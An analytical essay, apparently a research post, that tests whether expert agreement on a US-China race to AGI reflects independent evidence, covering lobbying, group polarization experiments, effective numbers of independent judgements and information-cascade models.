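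Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission and co-authored the 2025 strategy. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported in November that Schmidt had told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China, a shift from his earlier position. The reason for the shift is worth finding out, because new test results would add an independent source to the ledger, but a conversation with colleagues might not.

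Aschenbrenner treated Chinese mobilisation as a possibility, considering what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party joined the race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its "Manhattan Project-like" programme, and one of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report and its 344 endnotes for evidence of this. AGI came up only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. The claim in the Reuters story therefore traces back to Helberg and then to a report that offers no evidence for it.

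Lovely thinks the commission's failure to produce evidence is good evidence that China was not racing. Seth, a commenter on the post, also doubted that China was racing yet, but objected that Lovely had cited almost nothing either, and that a public plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Both have a point. The commission wanted a Manhattan Project, so it had a strong reason to publish any good evidence of a Chinese one, but it could not have published secret intelligence. Its silence should therefore only moderately lower the odds that China was racing.

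The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. By then some officials used "race" to mean something other than a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, who led AI policy there, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese, which makes the race a contest for customers. Counting the 2024 commission and the 2025 plan as two sources for a race to AGI would therefore combine two different claims.

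Chinese documents from the last two years are mixed on AGI. The AI+ Initiative does not mention it, according to Transformer, but the five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less ambitious. That line deserves its own row in the ledger, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, because a government racing to AGI would probably write something like it, but a government that only wanted to keep its options open might too. Amadori and colleagues also cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had called AGI the company's primary objective. That statement belongs in the ledger with those from other companies.

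The claim that the Chinese state is racing to AGI has some support, but less than the number of official American statements suggests. No published evidence supports the strongest of those statements, Helberg's.

### Company promotion is different from a cascade

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have promoted the race claim. Liu's Transformer article draws on it heavily and describes an industry that has used the claim to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation:

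- In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that American limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's submission to the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

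Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the premise that the United States is in a race with China. Anthropic argues that the United States must keep advanced chips from China to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. A company that would assert a race whether or not there was one adds almost no support to the claim. The claim could still be true, and Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say.

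Facts offered by a company should be traced separately. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Checking this requires knowing the year and whether the figure covered governments, armies or companies, because the company budgets for 2026 suggest that the United States is spending more. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, which is a reason to check Wang's claim but not evidence that it was wrong.

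Coordinated lobbyists repeat a message because they share an interest or a sponsor, not because earlier statements persuaded them, so their agreement is not an information cascade. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. The group did not need to infer anything from Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to arrive at a similar message.

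Lobbying is also less fragile than a cascade, since a campaign should last as long as its sponsors benefit from it. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's order on AI. If the model had been poor, an advocate could have argued that light regulation was keeping America ahead.

Lobbying can start a cascade, though. Suppose a congressional aide hears from a trade association, an advocacy group and two think tanks that China is about to overtake the United States, and doesn't know that one company funds all four. The aide reasonably takes them for four independent judgements and writes a memo. The aide's colleagues, who have no stake in the matter, trust the memo over their own doubts, and the view spreads without the company's help. AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology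 companies, says race rhetoric has grown from an occasional talking point into an institutional position backed by government, military and industry bodies. That makes it harder to trace, because newcomers encounter it as official policy.

### The critics' sources

People who deny that there is a race should face the same test. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that no race to AGI is under way. They give three general reasons: governments invest relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still move between laboratories and countries, and many leading models are free to download. They cite one source on what China in particular is doing, Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

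A year later, Rendall came to a similar view in a paper with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier paper for the point that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. On the origin of the race narrative, they quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes it almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States, and they also cite Triolo, Lovely and *When the Chips are Down*. A reader who counted all of these as separate denials would count Ó hÉigeartaigh at least three times. The paper also draws on some other sources, including an article in Nature on Chinese AI regulation, and it points readers to an NBC report on growing Chinese talk of superintelligence, which counts against its own view.

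Transformer and *When the Chips are Down* belong in one row, because Liu wrote the article and co-wrote the paper, and Hashim edits Transformer. The article discloses both facts, and also that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported CSET and RAND. The article names those two among the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The same foundation has therefore funded both people who spread the race claim and people who attack it, so a shared funder doesn't by itself show that two groups will reach the same conclusion.

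Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern goes back to the beginning of this history. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued this for nine years, so he has had time to learn the evidence well, but he also has a position to defend.

Other critical work contains little information about China's aims. An essay in Lawfare argues from the logic of the race metaphor and, like Graylin, objects that AI has no finish line. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge published an anthology with the stated purpose of challenging the arms-race narrative. Its contributors may have good arguments, but given that purpose, the number of them who reject the narrative doesn't show how many experts do.

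The better evidence on the critics' side comes from people who study China directly. Liu interviewed Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Graham Webster of Stanford and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, and also quotes Chan, whose testimony appears in several rows of the ledger. All four describe China as more interested in using AI than in racing to AGI. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's view because they can catch one another's misreadings. But they rely heavily on the same published plans and public statements to judge the state's aims, so all four could be wrong if China's leaders were hiding an AGI programme.

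A different kind of evidence would help more than a fifth person reading the same published plans. Liu points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI at scale would require. This observation should count as an independent source, because a government could leave AGI out of a published plan much more easily than it could hide taking thousands of chips from the companies using them.

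Both camps have fewer sources than supporters. But readers can check the critics' claims about Chinese policy against the public plans, while they have no way to check what Altman had heard.

### How much repeated reports are worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the Chinese state has a funded AGI programme. Three reports then assert that it does, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. What the reader should believe depends on the roots:

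| Where the three reports lead | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two independent sources | 1/4 × 2 × 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One shared source | 1/4 × 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| An assertion that people would make either way | 1/4 × 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The shared-source row assumes pure repetition. If the later authors tested the source, the answer lies somewhere between 33 and 67 percent.

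This method works when a reader can list the original sources, but nobody can reconstruct every link among 40 experts who have read many of the same things and talked to many of the same people. Statisticians have a formula for a simpler version of the problem, in which each expert estimates a number, such as the year in which a Chinese developer will match the largest American training run. Each estimate's error has a part that all the experts share, perhaps because they trust the same figure for chip production, and a part that is the expert's own. The correlation between any two experts' errors, written ρ, is the variance of the shared part divided by the variance of the whole error, where variance means the average squared size of an error.

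Averaging the estimates cancels much of the individual error, because some experts guess too early and others too late, but it leaves the shared error untouched. If one expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* experts has variance σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). The average of *k* fully independent experts would have variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of independent judgements:

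**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

For 40 experts with a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7, and the effective number is about 3. More experts barely help:

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

However many experts there are, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

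The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the reader takes a simple average. Real experts cluster, agreeing more within a think tank than between think tanks. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If the whole field always overestimates China, that bias stays in the average and the formula doesn't measure it. For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a race exists, the result is only a rough guide.

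In the formula, ρ is the correlation between experts' errors, which is easily confused with agreement. Two experts who are always right agree perfectly but share no errors. To estimate ρ, a researcher would need many past questions on which the experts gave separate answers and the truth later became known. The 0.3 here is only an example. Estimating ρ from how strongly experts agree about China today would be a mistake, because it would assume they are wrong.

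By the formula, adding another 40 experts from the same circle would raise the effective number only from 3.15 to 3.24. Adding one equally accurate expert whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 4.15, if the reader gave that person's estimate about a quarter of the total weight instead of one forty-first. Such a person might work from chip shipments or electricity use instead of policy documents, and might never have joined the debate about an AI race.

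## Test whether discussion among like-minded experts made views more extreme

Experts who start from different sources can still come to share errors if they talk to one another before anyone asks for their views. Tracing citations rarely reveals this. To tell whether discussion made people's views more extreme, a reader needs to know what they thought before and after it. Psychologists have collected this kind of evidence, though mostly from students and members of the public.

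### From the risky shift to group polarization

The research began with James Stoner's master's thesis at MIT, for which he gave groups of male graduate students in management 12 problems about risk. In one, a person with a secure job for life has an offer from a new company, and the students had to name the lowest chance of the company succeeding that would justify accepting. Each student answered alone, the group discussed the problem until it agreed on an answer, and each student then answered privately again. Twelve of the 13 groups accepted more risk than their members had accepted alone, contrary to what Sunstein describes as the conventional wisdom that groups compromise and avoid risk. When students answered privately again, 39 percent shifted toward risk, 16 percent shifted toward caution and the rest did not change.

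Other researchers soon replicated this "risky shift", but also found that groups became more cautious on some problems, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Groups shifted further in whichever direction their members already leaned, and the shift was largest when that initial leaning was strong.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect did not depend on risk. They asked French students for private ratings of President de Gaulle and of Americans, had them discuss each subject until they agreed, and then asked for private ratings again. The students began fairly favourable to de Gaulle and somewhat critical of Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after discussion. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, put the number of later experiments in the hundreds, whose results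 include greater hostility toward an out-group and more extreme political attitudes.

Sunstein (2000) makes two points about measurement in *Deliberative Trouble?* that matter when applying these results to experts. A group's joint decision can move without its members' private opinions moving, so a strongly worded workshop statement is poor evidence of what the participants believe. Also, "extreme" means far from the middle of whatever scale the experimenter chose, which may have nothing to do with the truth.

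### The Colorado experiment

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested group polarization on live political questions in 2005. They recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which leans left, and Colorado Springs, which leans right, and screened them so that each city's participants shared its political leaning. They formed ten groups, most with six members, each drawn from a single city. The groups discussed whether the United States should sign an international treaty on global warming, whether employers should give preference to members of disadvantaged groups, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants rated each proposal anonymously before and after discussing it with their group for about 15 minutes.

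On all three issues the liberals moved further left and the conservatives further right, as Fulay and Roy (2025) note in *The Empty Chair*. The change was most striking on the global warming treaty, where people in Colorado Springs went from nearly neutral to clearly opposed. Many groups had a fair amount of private disagreement before they talked, and much of it was gone 15 minutes later, while the views of the two cities had moved further apart.

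For someone counting expert opinions, the loss of variety matters as much as the shift. An observer who polled the Colorado Springs groups only after discussion would have found each one nearly unanimous, and could easily have mistaken its six members' ratings for independent judgements.

The second ratings were anonymous, so the participants probably weren't just trying to impress their neighbours. But they all discussed the question, so the results can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of thinking about it for another 15 minutes.

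A much larger experiment gives a similar result. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 online groups of three to discuss federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or live facial recognition by police. Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. The researchers mainly tested whether talking to a chatbot beforehand improved the discussion, but they also measured how far each person's view was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the average rose from 2.08 before discussion to 2.39 after it. In the 303 groups with members on both sides, it rose from 1.92 to 1.96, a change small enough to be chance.

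In Li and colleagues' study, some groups were one-sided because too few people on one side of an issue had signed up, not because of random assignment. This happened most often with public broadcasting, so something about that topic could explain part of the difference, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and for people's starting views.

### Why groups shift

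Psychologists have two standard explanations for why discussion makes a like-minded group more extreme. The first, called persuasive arguments, is that members hear reasons they didn't already know, most of which favor the side the group already leans toward. If so, new arguments should matter most. The second, called social comparison, is that members learn one another's positions and adjust their own. People like to think of themselves as slightly ahead of the average in whatever direction their group admires. For example, someone who thought they were unusually alert to a foreign threat discovers that everyone else in the room is just as alert, and takes a stronger position to stay ahead.

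In one early experiment, people who learned others' positions but heard no arguments shifted about half as far as people who held a discussion. This looks like social comparison, but Sunstein points out that people may have taken the others' positions as a sign of what was right.

A better test puts people from both sides in the same group. The two camps should move further apart if members mainly want to stand out in the direction their own side admires, and closer together if they mainly respond to arguments, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together, and the usual shift toward extremes was small by comparison. Sunstein adds that split groups converge most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on familiar controversies,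 such as capital punishment, where most people have already heard the arguments on both sides.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of 21 published articles concluded that social comparison and persuasive arguments both contribute to group polarization, and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* cites it for the view that both explanations have held up over time.

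Opinions can also harden when people hear no new arguments and learn nothing new about others' views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others do so. People's views became more extreme when they stated them repeatedly, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments and worked them into their own. An analyst who gives the same briefing 20 times may therefore grow surer of it each time.

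Gabbay and colleagues see a gap in the standard explanations. Each implies that any like-minded group will become more extreme, and neither explains how that shift survives the ordinary pressure on a group to agree. They propose that people often argue about something other than the thing they have to decide. Imagine three football fans who plan to bet $0, $3 and $7 on the same team. In dollars, the middle fan is closer to the cautious one. But the fans talk about the team's chances, and someone who grows steadily more confident will raise their bet faster and faster. In the simple model that Gabbay and colleagues use, the best bet *w* for someone who puts the chance of winning at *p* is:

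**w = (2p − 1) / (8αp(1 − p))**

Here α measures how much the person dislikes risk. With α at 0.067, a value from one of the paper's illustrations, the three bets correspond to chances of 50, 68 and 80 percent. When the fans compare chances, the middle fan is 12 points from the bold one and 18 from the cautious one. The middle and bold fans therefore form a majority and settle on $5, halfway between their bets, and the cautious fan gives in. Discussion raises the group's average bet from $3.33 to $5, even though the bold fan was no more stubborn than the others.

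Gabbay and colleagues studied how discussion changed bets in three-person online groups of knowledgeable fans. Each fan could bet up to $7 of charity money on whether the favourite would win by more than the bookmakers' expected margin, and everyone in a group had picked the same side. Among the 160 groups that agreed on a bet, those backing the favourite raised their average bet by $1.44. Those backing the underdog raised theirs by $0.19, which could easily be chance. The standard explanations don't predict this difference, because the underdog's supporters had arguments to share too. Gabbay and colleagues think the fans ended up discussing the easier question of which team would win. Backers of the favourite all leaned the same way on that question, but backers of the underdog did not, since a fan can expect a team to lose and still bet that it will lose narrowly. Among groups backing the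 favourite, the shift was also about twice as large when members' first bets were far apart ($1.82 against $0.92). It was about twice as large, too, when everyone could message everyone else instead of going through the middle member ($2.10 against $1.07).

Gabbay (2019), in *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, calls an easier question an "improper frame" when its neutral point differs from that of the actual decision. For example, a panel of China advisers deciding how tightly to restrict chip exports may spend its time on whether China is a serious competitor. Almost everyone agrees that it is, including people who doubt that tighter restrictions would help, so the panel could take a firm position on restrictions without having debated them.

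### How a reasonable shift can mislead

Suppose six analysts meet to discuss whether China's leaders have made it a funded priority to reach AGI before the United States. Each analyst rates the claim from 0 to 10. They start at 5, add a point for every argument in favour and subtract a point for every argument against.

Each analyst knows two arguments in favour, and all six know the same argument against, which is that China's AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI. So each of them privately rates the claim at 6. Some of their arguments overlap, and together the six know five different ones in favour:

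- The latest five-year plan mentions general artificial intelligence.
- The state is pouring resources into chips.
- Large Chinese companies talk about AGI.
- The Communist Party wants to overtake the United States in military technology.
- Talk of superintelligence is growing in China.

After the meeting, every analyst knows all five arguments. Each has heard three new ones in favour and none against, and now rates the claim at 9.

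People outside the room know four more arguments against the claim: Beijing has limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, it has failed to centralise computing power, it seems not to have known about DeepSeek's early progress, and the phrase in the five-year plan has a more modest literal meaning. Someone who knew all ten arguments would rate the claim at 5.

The same example works with probabilities. If the analysts start at even odds, and each argument in favour doubles the odds while each argument against halves them, the results are:

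| Who is judging | Arguments for | Arguments against | Rating | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst before the meeting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 67% |
| Any of the six after the meeting | 5 | 1 | 9 | 94% |
| Someone who also knows the outsiders' arguments | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Everyone in the meeting reasoned correctly and gave each argument its proper weight. Sunstein concludes that people in a polarizing group can be entirely rational and still end up wrong, because they heard a lopsided set of arguments.

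That excuses the analysts a little too much. People who know that everyone in the room leaned the same way should expect most of the arguments they haven't heard to favor the other side, and should moderate their views to allow for them. An analyst who guessed that outsiders knew three more arguments against the claim would have stayed at 6. But it is hard to give much weight to an argument you have never heard, and members of a close professional circle may not think of themselves as a selected group.

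The example also depends on what the outsiders know. If their four extra arguments had favoured the claim, the analysts' move to 9 would have been too small. Real arguments also differ in strength, and the one about the chip programme is among the weaker ones. A group's views can therefore become more extreme without becoming too extreme, so a reader has to look at the arguments the group didn't discuss.

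### When like-minded groups don't become more extreme

The political scientist James Fishkin has run many "deliberative polls", in which members of the public study an issue, discuss it and then give their opinions. Sunstein notes that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributes this to the briefing materials, which set out competing claims on each issue. In the analysts' meeting, such materials would have supplied the four missing arguments. But Fishkin's participants hold a range of views, so his results don't show how balanced materials affect people who already agree.

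Fulay and Roy cite research suggesting that members of a group that starts out in agreement can move back toward the middle if the discussion has enough structure, such as a moderator and fair background materials. It is less clear how much structure a group needs. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, all the participants had read a neutral briefing, and the one-sided groups still became more extreme. A page of basic facts may do little if nobody in the discussion argues the other side.

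The strongest contrary evidence comes from *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, in which Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that people tend to answer in ways that suit their party. Participants gave a numerical estimate, saw the estimates of others from their own party, and could then revise their own. The groups became more accurate and the gap between the parties narrowed, which suggests that echo chambers don't always amplify bias.

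Discussion can make a group more accurate when people who know the answer revise less than people who are guessing. Suppose five analysts estimate how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones, and the true figure is seven. One analyst has studied the test results and says seven. The others guess three, three, three and four, so the average is four. After seeing the average, the guessers move halfway toward it and the informed analyst doesn't move, which raises the average to 4.3. The group is now a little more accurate, even though most of its members began with the same bias. If the analyst who didn't move had been wrong and the true figure were three, the same revisions would have made the group less accurate.

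*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether influence helps or harms depends on how people's first estimates are distributed, together with how far a few people dominate the network. Nearly everyone in AI strategy reads some of the same writers, so the outcome could depend heavily on whether those writers are right.

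Becker's participants exchanged numbers, whereas the Colorado groups exchanged arguments. Becker's questions also had correct answers, and participants had a reason to find them. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports Becker's caution that a group may behave differently if its members want to stir up controversy. Group polarization isn't limited to matters of opinion, though, as experimenters have also found it on obscure factual questions, such as how far below sea level Sodom lay.

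Some parts of the race claim seem much closer to Becker's questions than others. Experts can check their estimates of the capability gap or of spending on chips against published figures, and discussing those estimates should usually make them more accurate. Nobody can look up whether superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, and the evidence on what China's leaders intend is thin. On these two questions, discussion among like-minded experts could most easily move their views away from the evidence.

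### What carries over to experts

Nearly all of these experiments used people who had no special knowledge of the subject and who would never meet again. AI strategy experts differ in both respects, and the two differences should have opposite effects on polarization. According to Sunstein, views that people have thought about a lot shift least, and a specialist who has followed Chinese policy for ten years will hear few new arguments at a workshop. But polarization is stronger when members feel they share an identity, and professional circles meet repeatedly. Sunstein expected repeated meetings to push a group further each time, perhaps past the position of its most extreme original member, but in 1999 he knew of no study that had tested this.

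Judges are one of the few professional groups for which relevant data exist. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied how often three-judge panels of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the decisions of government agencies. In cases where the judges' politics suggested they would oppose the agency, panels with appointees of both parties upheld its decision 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for panels appointed entirely by one party. Sunstein thinks group polarization probably contributed to the difference.

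The rest of the data fit that reading less well. In cases where the judges' politics would suggest sympathy for the agency, polarization should have led one-party panels to uphold it more often than mixed panels. They upheld it less often, 71 percent of the time against 86 percent. The first result could also arise because a judge from the other party can threaten an embarrassing dissent, which might restrain the majority without changing anyone's mind. Nobody recorded the judges' private views before they conferred. The study is decent evidence that a panel's make-up affects what professionals decide, but weak evidence that discussion makes their beliefs more extreme.

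Mock juries provide better measurements, though jurors are not professionals. Sunstein describes a study of about 300 juries in which discussion moved groups further toward the mild or severe punishment they already favored. But when the same juries set damages in dollars, awards tended to rise regardless of where the jurors had started. In a follow-up experiment, most of the participating law students said it was easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. Discussions of national security might have a similar imbalance, since urging preparation for the worst can sound prudent while urging calm can sound naive. If so, discussion could push estimates of China's ambitions upward even in a group with no initial leaning. This is a guess that the test described below could check.

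Experts may also know a contrary fact and never mention it. In another experiment that Sunstein reports, groups of three had to choose among candidates for a marketing job. Each member had only part of the information, but the combined information showed that one candidate was clearly the best match. Almost no group chose that person. Members shared favorable information about the leading candidate and unfavorable information about the others, and kept the rest to themselves. This bias was about twice as large in groups that met online.

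Meetings of like-minded people can still be useful. In mixed groups, people tend to discount what low-status members say, so a minority may need to meet separately to work out its case before presenting it to others. Analysts who doubt the race claim could need such meetings as much as those who believe it.

There appears to be no published study that measured AI strategy experts' views before and after discussion, though an unpublished one may exist. For now, the case that discussion has made these experts more extreme rests on analogy with students, jurors and members of the public. The analogy is good enough to justify testing for polarization, but not discounting the experts' agreement by any particular amount.

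### How to run a before-and-after test

The organiser of a workshop on AI and China could run the test with little extra work:

1. **Fix the statements.** Use specific ones, such as the five at the start of this inquiry, and ask for the probability that each is true.
2. **Collect private ratings.** Before the meeting, each expert sends their ratings to someone who will keep them confidential, along with every argument they know for and against each statement.
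3. **Form a comparison group.** Choose at random which experts will meet and which will only read the same papers, for about the same length of time.
4. **Keep a list of arguments.** A note-taker records each argument that comes up and how often people repeat it.
5. **Collect private ratings again.** Do this before the group drafts any joint statement, and once more a few weeks later.
6. **Supply what was missing.** Ask well-informed outsiders for their own arguments, send everyone those that never came up, and take a final rating.

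The comparison group matters because people's views can change without any discussion. Li and colleagues asked some participants to spend seven minutes writing about their opinion, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Before any discussion, those participants took slightly more extreme positions than others who had watched an unrelated video.

Suppose the average rises from 60 to 75 percent among experts who meet, and from 60 to 66 percent among those who only read. Reading accounts for 6 points of the 15-point rise, and the best estimate of discussion's effect is the remaining 9. If a group starts below 50 percent, a fall means its views became more extreme.

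A single workshop can't establish much, because people who talk to one another influence one another, so a group of four provides one result rather than four. Suppose the average shift varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, and varies by the same amount between sets of four readers who never meet. With six groups of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way, too wide to detect an effect of 9 points. With 24 of each, the margin falls to about 6 points, but that takes 192 experts, and that many may not be available.

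A cheaper design compares statements instead of people. Each group discusses a random selection of the statements and only reads about the others. Every group then serves as its own comparison, which removes much of the variation between groups. The weakness is that discussing China's chips may also change what people think about its aims.

The ratings and the list of arguments have to be read together:

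| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Readers move as far as the people who met | The papers changed minds, and discussion added little |
| People who met move further, and stay there after seeing the missing arguments | They pooled useful knowledge |
| People who met move further, then move back after seeing the missing arguments | The discussion was lopsided |
| People who met move further although hardly any new arguments came up | Social comparison, repetition or deference to colleagues |
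| Members listed contrary arguments beforehand but never raised them | The group had the information and did not use it |

These interpretations are uncertain. In the second case, for example, people may keep their views out of stubbornness, which is one reason to also ask the outsiders to rate the group's arguments.

The hardest part is finding the missing arguments, because the organiser probably belongs to the same circle as the participants. Specialists who disagree with the group are the best source. Fulay and Roy instead tried an AI tool at a three-day student assembly on campus sustainability, whose 19 members had volunteered and mostly cared about the subject already. The tool used the discussion to generate descriptions of people who were absent but affected (such as the owner of a small local business) and objections they might raise. The students agreed that it brought up perspectives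 they had missed, but some of its contributions were too general, and one student worried that it could become a poor substitute for inviting other people.

Replacing the experts with AI agents would be a mistake. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, simulated a group polarization experiment and found that instructions to the agents could increase discussion without making the groups' opinions more extreme. If a simulated workshop stayed moderate, that would therefore be weak evidence that a real one would too.

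Someone who has only the published report of a past workshop can still do part of this work by listing the report's arguments and comparing them with the ledger of evidence. If the ledger contains several strong items against the group's conclusion and the report mentions none of them, the participants either didn't know about them or didn't raise them. The next step could be to ask a few participants, separately and in private, whether they had heard of those items and how much the items would change their minds.

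## Test whether experts are copying earlier judgements

Experts can influence one another without meeting. An analyst who knows that several respected colleagues think China's leaders are trying to reach AGI first may sensibly agree with them, even if the documents the analyst has read suggest otherwise. When many analysts reason like this, they create an information cascade. Economists have worked out when a cascade should start, how often it leads a group to the wrong conclusion, and how easily the group changes its mind.

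### How a cascade begins

The simplest model comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They imagined people deciding in turn whether to adopt a new practice. The same model works for analysts who answer yes or no to a question, such as whether China's leaders have made reaching AGI first a funded priority. It makes four assumptions:

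- Before anyone speaks, yes and no are equally likely to be right.
- Each analyst holds one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer with probability *p*, somewhere above one half. The pieces are independent.
- Each analyst hears every earlier answer, but not the evidence behind it.
- Everyone wants only to be right, and an analyst who finds both answers equally likely tosses a coin.

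Suppose *p* is 0.6, so that one piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

The first analyst has only their own evidence to follow, so if they say yes, everyone can tell that the evidence favoured yes.

The second analyst hears that yes and says yes too if their own evidence agrees. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they toss a coin. A second yes therefore usually reflects a second favourable piece of evidence but sometimes only a coin toss, so its likelihood ratio is only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

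The third analyst has heard two yeses, which put the odds of yes at 1.5 × 1.14, or 1.71 to 1. If their own evidence points to no, they divide by 1.5, which leaves odds of 1.14 to 1, a probability of 53 percent. Yes is still the better answer, so they say yes whichever way their own evidence points, and nobody can infer that evidence from their answer.

The fourth analyst can work this out, so they ignore the third answer. That leaves them in the same position as the third analyst, so they also say yes, as does everyone after them.

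If the first two analysts disagree, their answers cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. When *p* is 0.6, each new pair has a 24 percent chance of disagreeing, so the chance that ten analysts will speak without starting a cascade is less than 0.1 percent.

### How often the crowd is wrong

Suppose the right answer is no. A wrong cascade then needs two yeses. The first analyst says yes with probability 1 − *p*. The second says yes if their evidence is also misleading, which has probability 1 − *p*, or if it is sound and the coin lands the wrong way, which has probability *p*/2. Multiplying gives (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. The pair might instead disagree, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and then the next pair faces the same chances. Dividing by the probability that a pair starts a cascade of either kind gives the overall result:

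**chance that a cascade is wrong = [(1 − p)(2 − p)/2] / (1 − p + p²)**

The table compares this with an analyst who works alone and with 41 analysts who publish their evidence and go with the majority.

| Accuracy of each piece of evidence (*p*) | One analyst alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | 41 analysts who pool their evidence are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | About 10% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | Under 1% |
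| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | Under 1% |

When each analyst's evidence is weak, a cascade of a thousand analysts is barely more reliable than one analyst judging alone. The exact figures depend on the assumption that undecided people flip a coin. In a later survey of the field, Bikhchandani and colleagues instead assume that undecided people follow their own evidence, so the second person's answer always reveals what their evidence was. The chance of a wrong cascade then falls to 31 percent when *p* is 0.6 and 16 percent when it is 0.7.

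The order in which experts speak matters. If the first analyst is known to have slightly better evidence than the rest, the second defers immediately, and the whole group's agreement rests on one piece of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first speaker were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second would then reveal some information too. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior. AI strategy tends to follow the opposite order, since well-connected people often publish first.

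### Why a cascade can break easily

In the example with *p* at 0.6, the odds stay at 1.71 to 1 however many analysts say yes. Suppose a news report then appears with a likelihood ratio of 1.15 against the claim. The next analyst whose own evidence points to no will put the odds just below even, and say no. The report is weaker than any single analyst's evidence, yet it reopens a question that a thousand people seemed to have settled. Analysts with favourable evidence will still say yes. For everyone to switch to no immediately, the report would need a ratio of about 2.6 against the claim.

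Occasional news of this kind makes a correct cascade more likely. With *p* at 0.75, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time without public news. An average of one public news item per thousand people raises this to 86 percent, and ten items raise it to 98 percent.

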